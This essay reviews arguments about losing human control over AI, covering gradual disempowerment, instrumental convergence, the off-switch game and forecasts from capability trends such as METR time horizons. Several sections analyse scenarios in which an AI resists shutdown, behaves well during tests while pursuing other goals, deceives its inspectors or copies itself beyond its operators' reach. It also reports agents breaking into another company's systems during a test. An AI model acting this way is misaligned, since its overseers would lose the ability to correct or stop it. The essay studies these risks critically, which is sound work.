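Kaczynski says little about why people would be worse off if every machine did its job properly. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote, shop and strike, but also because these systems can't function without human work and thought. This reliance on people is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. If AI removes that dependence, institutions could gradually stop serving people even while each AI system follows its instructions.

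In the economy, the mechanism has five steps:

1. At present, consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy, and about 60% of its output goes to pay for labour. People can buy what they want mainly because their work is useful to somebody.
2. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved to other work. AI may be able to do the other work as well.
3. Firms adopt AI because it is fast and they can copy it cheaply. Firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind. Workers and employers stop investing in skills that they expect machines to have soon.
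4. Income moves away from wages, and AI systems make more of the decisions about investment, hiring and purchases. Production follows the money, so a smaller share of it serves households.
5. People may stay rich but lose influence over what the economy does. In the worse case, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy, and they struggle to afford necessities.

Kulveit and colleagues also present a simplified model in which wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. If the model is right, rising pay would be a poor sign that people are safe.

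The argument about culture starts from the idea that beliefs, habits and stories compete to spread. Until now they could spread only through people, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. This limit weakens as AI systems take over more of the work of writing, selecting and passing on culture. People have good reasons to let them, since an AI companion can offer patience and affection that many people lack in their lives. The persona "Sydney", which appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, is a small example of culture spreading through AI systems. Users posted its volatile conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the texts entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting.

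Finally, states need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If most revenue comes from AI profits, a government has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. If machines replace police and soldiers, nobody is left to refuse an order. Better surveillance also lets the state stop a protest before it grows. If AI systems draft and interpret the laws, people may no longer understand the rules well enough to challenge them.

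Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another. A company that profits from AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Attempts to fix the problem can also backfire. Suppose a government taxes AI firms and pays everyone an income. That replaces lost wages, but citizens who used to fund the state now depend on it, and the state can threaten to stop paying. Kulveit and colleagues answer the objection that people would notice and act by arguing that the institutions people would act through are changing too.

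The best historical evidence for the theory's claim about states comes from countries that live on oil revenue, which are often less responsive to their citizens. But political scientists disagree about how far oil causes this, and Norway stayed democratic after it found oil. Pensioners are also hard to reconcile with the theory, because they do little paid work, yet politicians in rich democracies court them for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could fairly reply that people still run Norway's ministries and police, so the theory has never been fully tested, but this also means that history can't confirm it.

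The theory also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, says they all assume uninterrupted technical progress. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) reject the idea that AI inherently favours replacing people, and argue that developers could put more effort into tools that make workers more capable. Kulveit and colleagues have shown that pressures towards disempowerment exist, but their claim that the result would be irreversible is much less secure.

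### Slow adoption and human control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the leading alternative view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to be "normal" in the way electricity was, transforming society over decades, with people and organisations in charge. American factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of algorithms to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse, and found that most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

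The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replied that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may be slow to buy an AI system, but in one study 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that such surveys often count harmless uses like transcribing notes. In another survey, only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These figures are too old to describe AI use today, and the two surveys measured partly different things.

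The speed of adoption matters less to the argument about delegation than this dispute suggests. Slow adoption would delay the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but the process could still happen over fifty years. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that even if AI's effects are gradual, it does not follow that AI is a normal technology.

The argument about control is more important. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more of their working lives specifying tasks for AI and supervising it. They think firms will want this because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did well, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and was due to close. Regulation has also ended races to cut corners on safety in industries such as steamboats and meatpacking.

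They admit that social media went differently, partly because its harms are hard to trace to a particular product. Gradual disempowerment is more like social media than a car crash. If workers slowly lose bargaining power, or legislators come to rely on advice they can't check, investigators have no accident to examine and perhaps no single company to blame.

Both sides agree that requiring a person to approve every machine decision would fail, because the person would end up approving decisions without checking them, or a competitor without the rule would win. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cut-outs. These suit a machine that breaks its instructions, but they help less when thousands of machines all follow their instructions and the combined result gets worse.

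### Machines with the wrong goal

The argument from divergent goals begins with Wiener's 1960 article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener had noticed that a program could learn to play draughts better than the man who wrote it. He imagined a similar machine that learned to fight wars from simulated games. If its rules for victory didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and sacrifice the country's survival. He advised people to be sure of a machine's purpose before they start it.

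Good added a way for machines to become far more capable. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Bostrom connected the two ideas in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable machine need not share human values. He also argued that very different final goals lead to some of the same intermediate ones. Whether its final goal is to cure cancer or make paperclips, a machine can usually do more to achieve it by staying switched on, keeping that goal and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explained the reason for staying switched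 on more simply in *Human Compatible* (2019): "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The machine needs no fear or survival instinct, only the ability to work out that being switched off would stop it from finishing the job.

The full argument needs four premises:

- **Capability.** Some AI systems become able to overcome the people who try to correct them.
- **Goals that differ.** At least one such system pursues something its makers did not intend.
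- **Incentive to keep control.** Its goal gives it a reason to resist correction.
- **Failure to notice or stop it.** People do not detect the problem, or cannot act on it in time.

### How capable machines could become

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues against the idea that machines could quickly become far more intelligent than people by improving themselves. He concentrates on the growth this would require. In one of Bostrom's models, the first doubling of intelligence takes 7.5 months. By 17.9 months the machine is a thousand times as intelligent as at the start, and its intelligence approaches infinity as the time nears 18 months. Thorstad argues that a claim of such growth needs very strong evidence, because fast growth often slows down. For example, a well-known 1960 model of world population, fitted to past growth,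 predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

His most useful objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced over 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. His other objections concern bottlenecks, physical limits and the modest gains in performance that large increases in computing power have brought.

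How quickly an AI system could improve itself depends partly on how much work each improvement takes. Suppose a system takes two years to double its own research ability, and a system that is twice as able works twice as fast. If every doubling takes the same amount of work, the next one takes a year, the one after that six months, and so on. If each doubling takes more work than the last, the extra difficulty can cancel the extra speed. The starting figures here are invented, and the others are calculated from them.

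| Work needed for each doubling | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold |
|---|---|
| The same as the one before | 4 years |
| 1.5 times the one before | 7.5 years |
| Twice the one before | 20 years |
| Three times the one before | About 227 years |

So diminishing returns rule out an intelligence explosion only if they are steep enough, and one of Thorstad's own examples suggests they might not be. Computer chips doubled in capacity about every two years between 1971 and 2014, while the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold. Over those roughly 21 doublings, each one took only about 15% more research than the last, far less than the twofold rise at which growth stops accelerating.

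The comparison is loose, because a chip with twice the capacity doesn't make a researcher twice as able. Counting chip doublings gives the claim that intelligence has grown 33-million-fold in fifty years, and Thorstad himself asks what "intelligence" could mean there. Research also takes factories, experiments and time. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a machine can't remove such outside limits by improving its own design, though they admit in a footnote to their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems begin to improve themselves.

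Thorstad has shown that nobody has good grounds for confidence in an intelligence explosion, but the capability premise doesn't require one. A machine could get past a particular security team without being a thousand times cleverer than people, especially if many copies worked together. Delegation doesn't require an explosion either, only machines that do most jobs better or more cheaply than people.

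### Whether its goals would differ

Nobody can write down everything people care about, so any stated goal leaves something out. For example, a machine told to shorten a hospital's waiting list might send patients home too early. In a well-known case that Narayanan and Kapoor mention, a program meant to win a boat race learned to circle endlessly and hit the same targets because that scored points.

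"AI as Normal Technology" answers Bostrom's paperclip example by arguing that a machine that took instructions so literally would never get near an important decision. If someone sends a robot to fetch paperclips quickly and it tries to steal them, its owners will shut it down and redesign it. Organisations give systems more responsibility only after they have done well with less. This is a good answer when the machine's fault is stupidity. It works less well for a system that understands what its makers want but pursues something else and behaves well during tests, because passing would then show only that the system knew how to pass.

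Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AI systems to look for deceit. This may work, but only if the inspectors keep up with the systems they inspect. The need for these checks also means that gradual promotion isn't enough protection by itself.

### Why a machine might resist correction

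A machine can have a goal without resisting being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) shows this with a mathematical model of a machine that has the goal of helping a person but is uncertain what that person wants. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide.

Suppose the machine assigns its plan a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits and lets the person decide whether to switch it off, a person who judges correctly will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6, the highest of the three.

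However, this depends on the machine being uncertain about its plan and on the person judging the plan well. A machine that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by waiting. If the person is wrong half the time, waiting is worth only 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = +1, so the machine does better to go ahead. People will misjudge decisions more often as the decisions become more complex, which connects the argument to delegation. The model also assumes that engineers can do the hard part, which is to build a machine whose goal really is what the person wants.

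A machine with a fixed goal and no such doubt does have a reason to resist, but not always a strong one. Resistance may do more to hinder the goal than to advance it if the system has a small task, a short deadline and little chance of success against its operators. The incentive is greatest for systems that pursue open-ended goals over long periods, and companies can decide how many of those to build.

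### Why people might not just unplug it

The simplest objection is that people can cut off a machine's electricity. This is a good objection for almost every computer in use today. It fails only under particular conditions, which differ between the two routes.

People who have delegated decisions to machines can still switch them off, but the disruption would be too great. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Most services recovered within days, partly because staff could fall back on manual methods and knew how to repair the machines. Switching off becomes far more disruptive if nobody has practised the manual methods for thirty years. Winner's deliberate disconnections would at least show how much disruption to expect.

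If a system's goals differ from those of the people running it, they might not know that they should shut it down, or it might already have copied itself to computers they can't find. A system that expects them to object has a reason to behave well until it is ready to act. These replies assume that the system is very skilled, though. A copy needs suitable hardware and somebody to pay for it, and stealing the hardware or the money leaves traces.

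Narayanan and Kapoor would make this harder still by limiting the power of every AI system. Each system would have access only to what its task requires, people could undo its actions, and important infrastructure would have its own defences. They argue that it is easier to keep power away from a capable system than to guarantee that a powerful one behaves well. This is sensible engineering, but it works only if the companies concerned do it.

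Slow adoption isn't a reliable safeguard here either. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. The same is true of a misbehaving system inside the company that built it. The question is no longer purely theoretical, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test in 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan now seek a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and the AI safety community in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026).

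### What theory can and cannot show

None of these objections shows that either route is impossible. A society could come to depend on machines it no longer understands, and a machine could have reasons to resist correction without being malicious. According to the theory, an intelligence explosion requires research ability to grow faster than research gets harder, and delegation becomes permanent only if people lose both the skills to manage without the machines and the political power to insist on changing them.

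But a coherent story can still be very unlikely. All four premises about divergent goals have to hold for the same system at the same time, and reasoning about imaginary machines can't establish how often that would happen. The off-switch model doesn't measure how much doubt a real system has, just as the table of doublings doesn't identify which row describes AI research.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk", meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further observations settled the matter. The AI Futures Project objects to giving such risks a low priority, and the asteroid example supports its objection, since astronomers responded to their uncertainty by watching more closely.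 But the astronomers knew to measure the asteroid's orbit, while AI researchers first have to work out which measurements would show whether people are losing control.

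## Projecting technological trends

Most measurements of technology concern capability, meaning what a technology can do and how cheaply. They matter to the warning because they can test whether many technologies are changing fast at once, which von Neumann and Joy largely took for granted, and because they let forecasters extrapolate, or extend a measured trend beyond the data. Extrapolation has worked well for some technologies, provided the forecaster allows for a wide margin of error, and very badly for others.

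### Which technologies are improving quickly

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. He eventually settled on a doubling every two years, now known as Moore's law. This is exponential growth, in which something grows by the same percentage each year. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested whether other technologies improve in the same way. They collected 10 to 39 years of cost and production records for each of 62 technologies, including computer memory, industrial chemicals, solar panels and beer. Costs tended to fall exponentially, though some records were very noisy. Computing followed the same pattern as the rest and differed only in its speed.

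These technologies had good records, which most inventions lack. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) tried to cover nearly everything. They sorted about five million US patents granted between 1976 and 2015 into 1,757 fields and estimated how fast each field improves.

Singh and colleagues used patent citations to estimate how fast 1,757 fields of technology improve. A patent is central if it lies on many of the citation paths that connect older inventions to newer ones. Among 30 technologies whose performance researchers had measured directly, those with more central patents had improved faster. Singh and colleagues fitted an equation to those 30 and applied it to all 1,757 fields. They estimated that about 83% of fields improve by less than 25% a year and more than 60% by less than 12.5%, a rate at which performance doubles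 in about six years. Only 201 fields, fewer than one in eight, improve faster than computer chips.

| Field | Estimated improvement per year |
|---|---|
| Managing computer networks | 228.8% |
| Managing data, including databases | 178.1% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 36.5% |
| Internal combustion engines | 14.0% |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 7.1% |
| Enzyme reactions for making, detecting or copying biological molecules | 5.6% |
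| Candles | 2.8% |

The 20 fastest-improving fields all involve software, where the estimates are hardest to check because almost nobody has measured performance over long periods. Singh and colleagues score centrality from 0 to 1, and in their equation an error of 0.05 changes the estimated rate by about 36%. The broad ranking is therefore more believable than a specific rate like 228.8%. The patent data also end in 2015, before the current generation of AI.

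Biotechnology looks slow in this table, but DNA sequencing improved faster than any of the other 65 technologies in Farmer and Lafond (2015), *How predictable is technological progress?*, with costs falling by more than half in a typical year. Both findings can be true because the patent field covers a great deal of laboratory chemistry, most of which may improve slowly while one important tool becomes thousands of times cheaper. For someone worried about engineered pathogens, the cost of the tools needed to make them matters far more than the field's average rate of improvement. Nobody has built a self-copying nanomachine, so there is no trend to measure.

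Keeping a trend going can also require more and more research effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, compared research effort with results in various industries, products and firms. They found that effort rose substantially while results per researcher fell sharply. Their examples include the chip research that Thorstad cited. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the decline in chip research productivity at about 6.8% a year, which halves each researcher's productivity roughly every ten years.

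Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the study, objects to treating exponential growth as normal. Today's researchers double the capacity of a chip that is already tens of millions of times denser than the early ones, so it is not surprising that the work takes more people. That is a fair point about the word "harder", but it doesn't help a forecaster, because the trend still depends on somebody paying for an ever larger research effort. If budgets stop growing, progress should slow even if nobody reaches a physical limit.

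Most technologies are improving, but only a minority are improving fast, and those are mainly in computing and communications. This weakens the claim that many separate technologies are all advancing rapidly. The concern remains, though, because other fields use computers. A biologist with better software can work faster even if the lab equipment stays the same. Singh and colleagues suggest that the fastest fields may themselves improve partly by borrowing advances from elsewhere.

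### How the error in a forecast grows

A straight line through past data gives one number for each future year and says nothing about how wrong it might be. Farmer and Lafond worked out the likely error. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, which means that each year it moves by a steady amount plus an unpredictable shock:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the log of the cost in year t, μ is the drift (negative when costs fall) and n(t) is that year's shock. The shocks accumulate. If a silicon shortage makes solar panels more expensive this year, next year's change starts from the higher price, and the price has no tendency to return to its earlier trend line.

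To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster takes the latest log cost and adds τ times the estimated drift. The expected squared error, measured in units of the technology's own volatility, is

Ξ(τ) = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift, and must be more than 3. The τ inside the second bracket comes from future shocks. The τ²/m comes from having estimated the drift imperfectly, and it grows faster, because a small mistake about the slope matters more the further the line extends. The fraction in front allows for uncertainty about the volatility. Multiplying the square root of Ξ by K, the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, gives the typical error in log cost.

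Farmer and Lafond applied their method to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. From 33 yearly changes they estimated μ = −0.10 and K = 0.15. A forecast for 2030 looks 17 years ahead:

- The central forecast is a change in log cost of 17 × −0.10 = −1.7. Since e^−1.7 is about 0.18, the price falls to about $0.15.
- The expected squared error is Ξ = (32/30) × (17 + 17²/33), or about 27.5.
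- The typical error in log cost is 0.15 × √27.5, or about 0.79. Since e^0.79 is about 2.2, the price could easily be 2.2 times higher or lower, which gives a range from about $0.07 to $0.33.

They then tested the method by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date with only the data available then and comparing the forecast with what happened. They made more than 6,000 such forecasts for 53 technologies. Errors grew with the length of the forecast in the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Corrected for this, the forecast for solar panel prices in 2030 has a typical error of a factor of about 2.8 and gives roughly a 5% chance that panels will cost at least as much as in 2013. By 2024, Chinese factories were selling panels for less than $0.15 a watt, so the central forecast was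 too cautious.

The formula also shows why a short record is a poor basis for a long forecast. The table gives the factor by which a typical forecast would be too high or too low, calculated using the uncorrected formula and the volatility of solar panels.

| Years ahead | With 33 yearly changes | With 5 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 8.3 |

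Farmer and Lafond made the forecasting problem somewhat easier by dropping 13 of their original 66 technologies because their improvement was not statistically significant. One of these was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. They judged significance from the complete records, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. There were also signs that progress beyond about 11 years was slower than forecast. Technologies that improve faster also tend to be more volatile, so forecasts of the rapid trends that alarm people most have the widest margins of error.

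### Whether progress follows time or effort

Nagy and colleagues compared several rules for predicting costs. Moore's law in its general form says that cost falls exponentially with time. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft, says that cost falls as people make more of something:

Moore: cost = A × e^(−rt)

Wright: cost = B × x^(−w)

Here t is time, x is the total number of units ever made, and the other letters are constants. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but only by a small margin.

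If Wright's law is the real mechanism, people can control the pace of improvement by slowing production, whereas if Moore's law is, costs will keep falling whatever anyone does. Past data can hardly show which rule is right, because production has usually grown exponentially as well. For example, if each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%, and total production doubles every 2.3 years, cost falls by a steady 10% or so a year, which is also the pattern Moore's law predicts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when one rule makes a large error, the other usually makes a similar error in the same direction.

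War production is a better test, because governments raised output for reasons that had little to do with falling costs. Singh and colleagues cite a 2020 study of American military products in the Second World War, in which experience and the passage of time each accounted for about half of the fall in cost. If that is typical, limiting production would slow a technology's progress but not stop it. Either way, a smooth curve is not evidence that people cannot influence progress.

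### What Kahn and Wiener got right

In *The Year 2000* (1967), the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright had a panel grade the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), eight experts rated each item from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), and Albright counted an item as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

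About 45 of the 100 forecasts passed. When Albright divided the list into nine fields, about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with about 50% or less in every other field. The best-rated forecasts included the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst.

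Albright explains that computing and communications already had sustained trends in 1967, with components visibly becoming cheaper and more capable. The lower prices also let more people experiment with inventions that used these components, and their work kept the trends going. He advises forecasters to look for this kind of feedback loop.

Albright's advice is sensible, but he drew it from the same 100 forecasts that it explains, and many other trends looked solid in the 1960s. Passenger travel had been getting faster for more than a century, and Concorde was about to make it faster still, yet most passengers today fly no faster than they did in 1967. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, argues that projecting the historical pace of progress in materials, transport and medicines would have led forecasters to expect far more than people got. Electronics was the one area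 where they would have expected too little. To use Albright's rule, forecasters therefore need a way to tell in advance which trends will last, and a chart of past progress doesn't provide one.

The list also suggests how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates, and they described a second list of "less likely" developments as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Muehlhauser points out that odds of five to one imply a probability of up to 83%, so they must have thought the items on the main list more likely than that. If they gave each of the 100 items a 90% chance and 45 came true, their Brier score is about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

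Muehlhauser cautions that many items were vague, such as new techniques for keeping fit, and that nobody asked other experts in 1967 to predict the same things, so there is no standard for comparison. Still, a team of professional forecasters with years to prepare seems to have been about twice as confident as it should have been.

### The population curve that reached infinity

Thorstad's objection to rapid machine self-improvement mentioned a formula that predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. It came from Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois, who published it in the journal *Science* in 1960. They argued that human beings differ from fruit flies in a bottle. Flies compete for a fixed supply of food, so crowding slows their growth. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might develop better technology and grow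 faster. They expressed this as

dN/dt = a × N^(1 + 1/k)

where N is the population, dN/dt is its growth per year, and a and k are constants. In ordinary exponential growth the exponent of N is 1, and the population doubles at regular intervals. Here the exponent is larger, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Solving the equation gives

N = C / (T − t)^k

where t is the date and C is a constant. As t approaches T, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the population approaches infinity. Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained C = 179 billion, k = 0.99 and T = 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve.

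For mid-2000, T − t is 26.37. Raising this to the power 0.99 gives about 25.5, and dividing 179 billion by 25.5 gives 7.0 billion.

| Middle of the year | Population on the curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2026 | About 480 billion | About 8.3 billion |

The formula looked very accurate for several decades. Umpleby lists checks published in *Science* in 1975 and 1987, the second titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, Willms puts the population ahead of the curve even in 1994, the halfway point. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, a researcher's blog post, the data began to diverge from the curve around 2000.

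The growth rate showed the problem much earlier than the total population did. On this curve, yearly growth is k divided by the time remaining, so it has to keep rising. The formula required about 2.1% growth in 1980 and about 3.8% in 2000. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s, then fell to about 1.8% by 1980 and 1.3% by 2000. Large families became less common in many countries as fewer children died, more girls went to school and contraception became available. The total stayed close to the curve for years after growth began to fall, because it had started slightly ahead and a population as large as the world's changes slowly. During those years, someone who checked only the total would have missed that the theory's mechanism had stopped working.

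The formula failed because it did not account for people deciding to have fewer children. It reflected a real pattern in the past, when better farming and medicine helped populations grow. But cooperation can also give people reasons and means to have smaller families, and no one could have predicted from two thousand years of population estimates when that effect would become the stronger one.

The close fit also gave a false sense of precision. Von Foerster and his colleagues put the margin of error on the date at about five and a half years, but according to the same blog post, a curve with k = 1.17 that reaches infinity around 2100 also fits reasonably well. Von Foerster's group also argued that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their data, since 68 years is a small addition to nearly two thousand. But they were extrapolating population from under 3 billion to infinity. When a formula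 produces an infinite number of anything on a given date, something must change before then, but the formula can't be used to predict what will change or when.

TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster did not really believe the prediction and used it to attract attention. He wanted people to limit families to a little over two children on average, and the world average is now close to that. The paper was therefore a warning as well as a bad forecast, though it probably had little to do with most of the decline in family size.

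### AI trends in 2026

The most widely used trend in AI today is in the time horizon, a measure from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's staff collect tasks, mostly in software, and time skilled people doing them. They run an AI model on the same tasks and fit a curve to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve shows a 50% success rate. The model itself may finish a task with a length of one hour in minutes.

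*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR's chart also included an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of 16 hours or more.

Analysts agree that the horizon has grown quickly, but their estimates of the pace depend on where the trend line begins. In METR's January table, the doubling time was about 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Several later estimates are around four months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute calculated 4.2 months from METR's figures for the tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The AI Futures Project and Anthropic have given similar numbers.

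These differences greatly affect extrapolations. The table shows how long models would take to progress from a 16-hour horizon to tasks that take a person a working month (167 hours) or a working year (2,000 hours), if the trend continues.

| Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 20 months |
| 4.2 months | 14 months | 29 months |
| 196 days | 22 months | 45 months |

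A shorter window may capture a real acceleration, but it contains less evidence. Farmer and Lafond tested their formula on costs, so it doesn't apply directly to AI horizons, though the same reasoning does. When a forecast extends as far ahead as the record goes back, half of the expected squared error comes from not knowing the slope. For a forecaster who relies on the trend since 2024, that happens about two years ahead.

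Statistical choices also affect time horizon estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) described a correction that reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% reduction amounts to only about a month of progress.

A more serious difficulty is that METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, as it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need enough tasks that it often fails. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies beyond the data, and small changes in a few results can move the estimate a long way. Longer tasks are expensive to make because each one requires paying skilled people for days or weeks of work. The trend therefore became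 hardest to measure when it reached the task lengths that matter most to the argument about control.

Other tests have also reached their ceiling. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked, notes that leading tests often do so within two years. When FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. About 14 months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, and Epoch declared the test saturated.

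Epoch also combines many tests into a Capabilities Index, which avoids relying on any one of them. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reported that the best score had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. In September 2026, Epoch estimated the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024, about the same as the earlier figure of 15. On this measure, progress accelerated once and then held steady. But the index has no natural unit, and nobody can say what another 14 points would allow a system to do in an office or a laboratory.

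Together, these measures are good evidence that AI systems are rapidly improving at tasks that people can specify and grade. They are weaker evidence about messy work, where the goal changes partway through and there is no set answer to grade against. A 50% success rate is also far from dependable. A system with an even chance of completing each stage of a five-stage project would complete all five only about 3% of the time, unless somebody corrected it along the way.

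The population formula suggests that forecasters should watch whether the causes of a trend continue, as well as whether the latest model lies on the trend line. AI developers have relied on fast-growing spending on chips and research, and they increasingly use AI to help build new AI systems. If spending levels off, progress may slow before the trend line shows it. Progress may also speed up if AI systems take over more of the research, a cause that older data don't reflect.

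### From capability to control

These curves show only how much a technology costs or what it can do. To predict a loss of control from them, a forecaster needs the additional premise that capability is growing faster than the ability to manage it.

A steep curve of cost or performance doesn't show that a technology will become harder to control. Solar panels became more than 2,000 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013 without any loss of control. Nuclear electricity became more expensive over much of that period, yet the spread of nuclear technology created one of the hardest control problems in history. More capability can also help the people in charge. A laboratory that can sequence DNA cheaply can identify a new virus within days, and an AI system that reads code well can look for faults in another system's work. Whether added capability does more for the people who supervise a technology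 or for whatever escapes their supervision varies from case to case.

The share of AI research that AI systems do themselves is more relevant to human control, since it tracks how much work people have delegated. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink their assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than half of it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, but it used its own models to make the ratings. Even an accurate figure would not show whether a laboratory had kept control of the work, which depends on whether it could quickly take the work back. It may be unable to do so if it has lost the staff who understood the work.

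A measurement of control would have to test that difference directly, and one way to do so is Winner's idea of disconnecting systems on purpose. A hospital or a power company could switch off an automated system once a year, under safe conditions, and time how long its staff took to restore the service by hand. If the times grew longer each year, forecasters could compare that trend in control with the trend in capability.

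## How earlier forecasts and warnings turned out

Nobody has measured human control over technology for long enough to show a trend. But forecasters have been predicting the effects of technology for decades, and many of the dates they gave have passed, so we can check how often they were right and what kinds of mistakes they made.

### A count of 435 forecasts

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) checked predictions that governments, international bodies and research institutes had made at least ten years ahead. Mullins's team at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology started with 17 documents, including Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000*, the environmental study *The Limits to Growth* (1972) and the first report of the UN's climate panel (1990). The team dropped one document because it only repeated other people's forecasts. The other 16 contained 761 forecasts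 clear enough to assess, and the team found the facts needed to check 435 of them.

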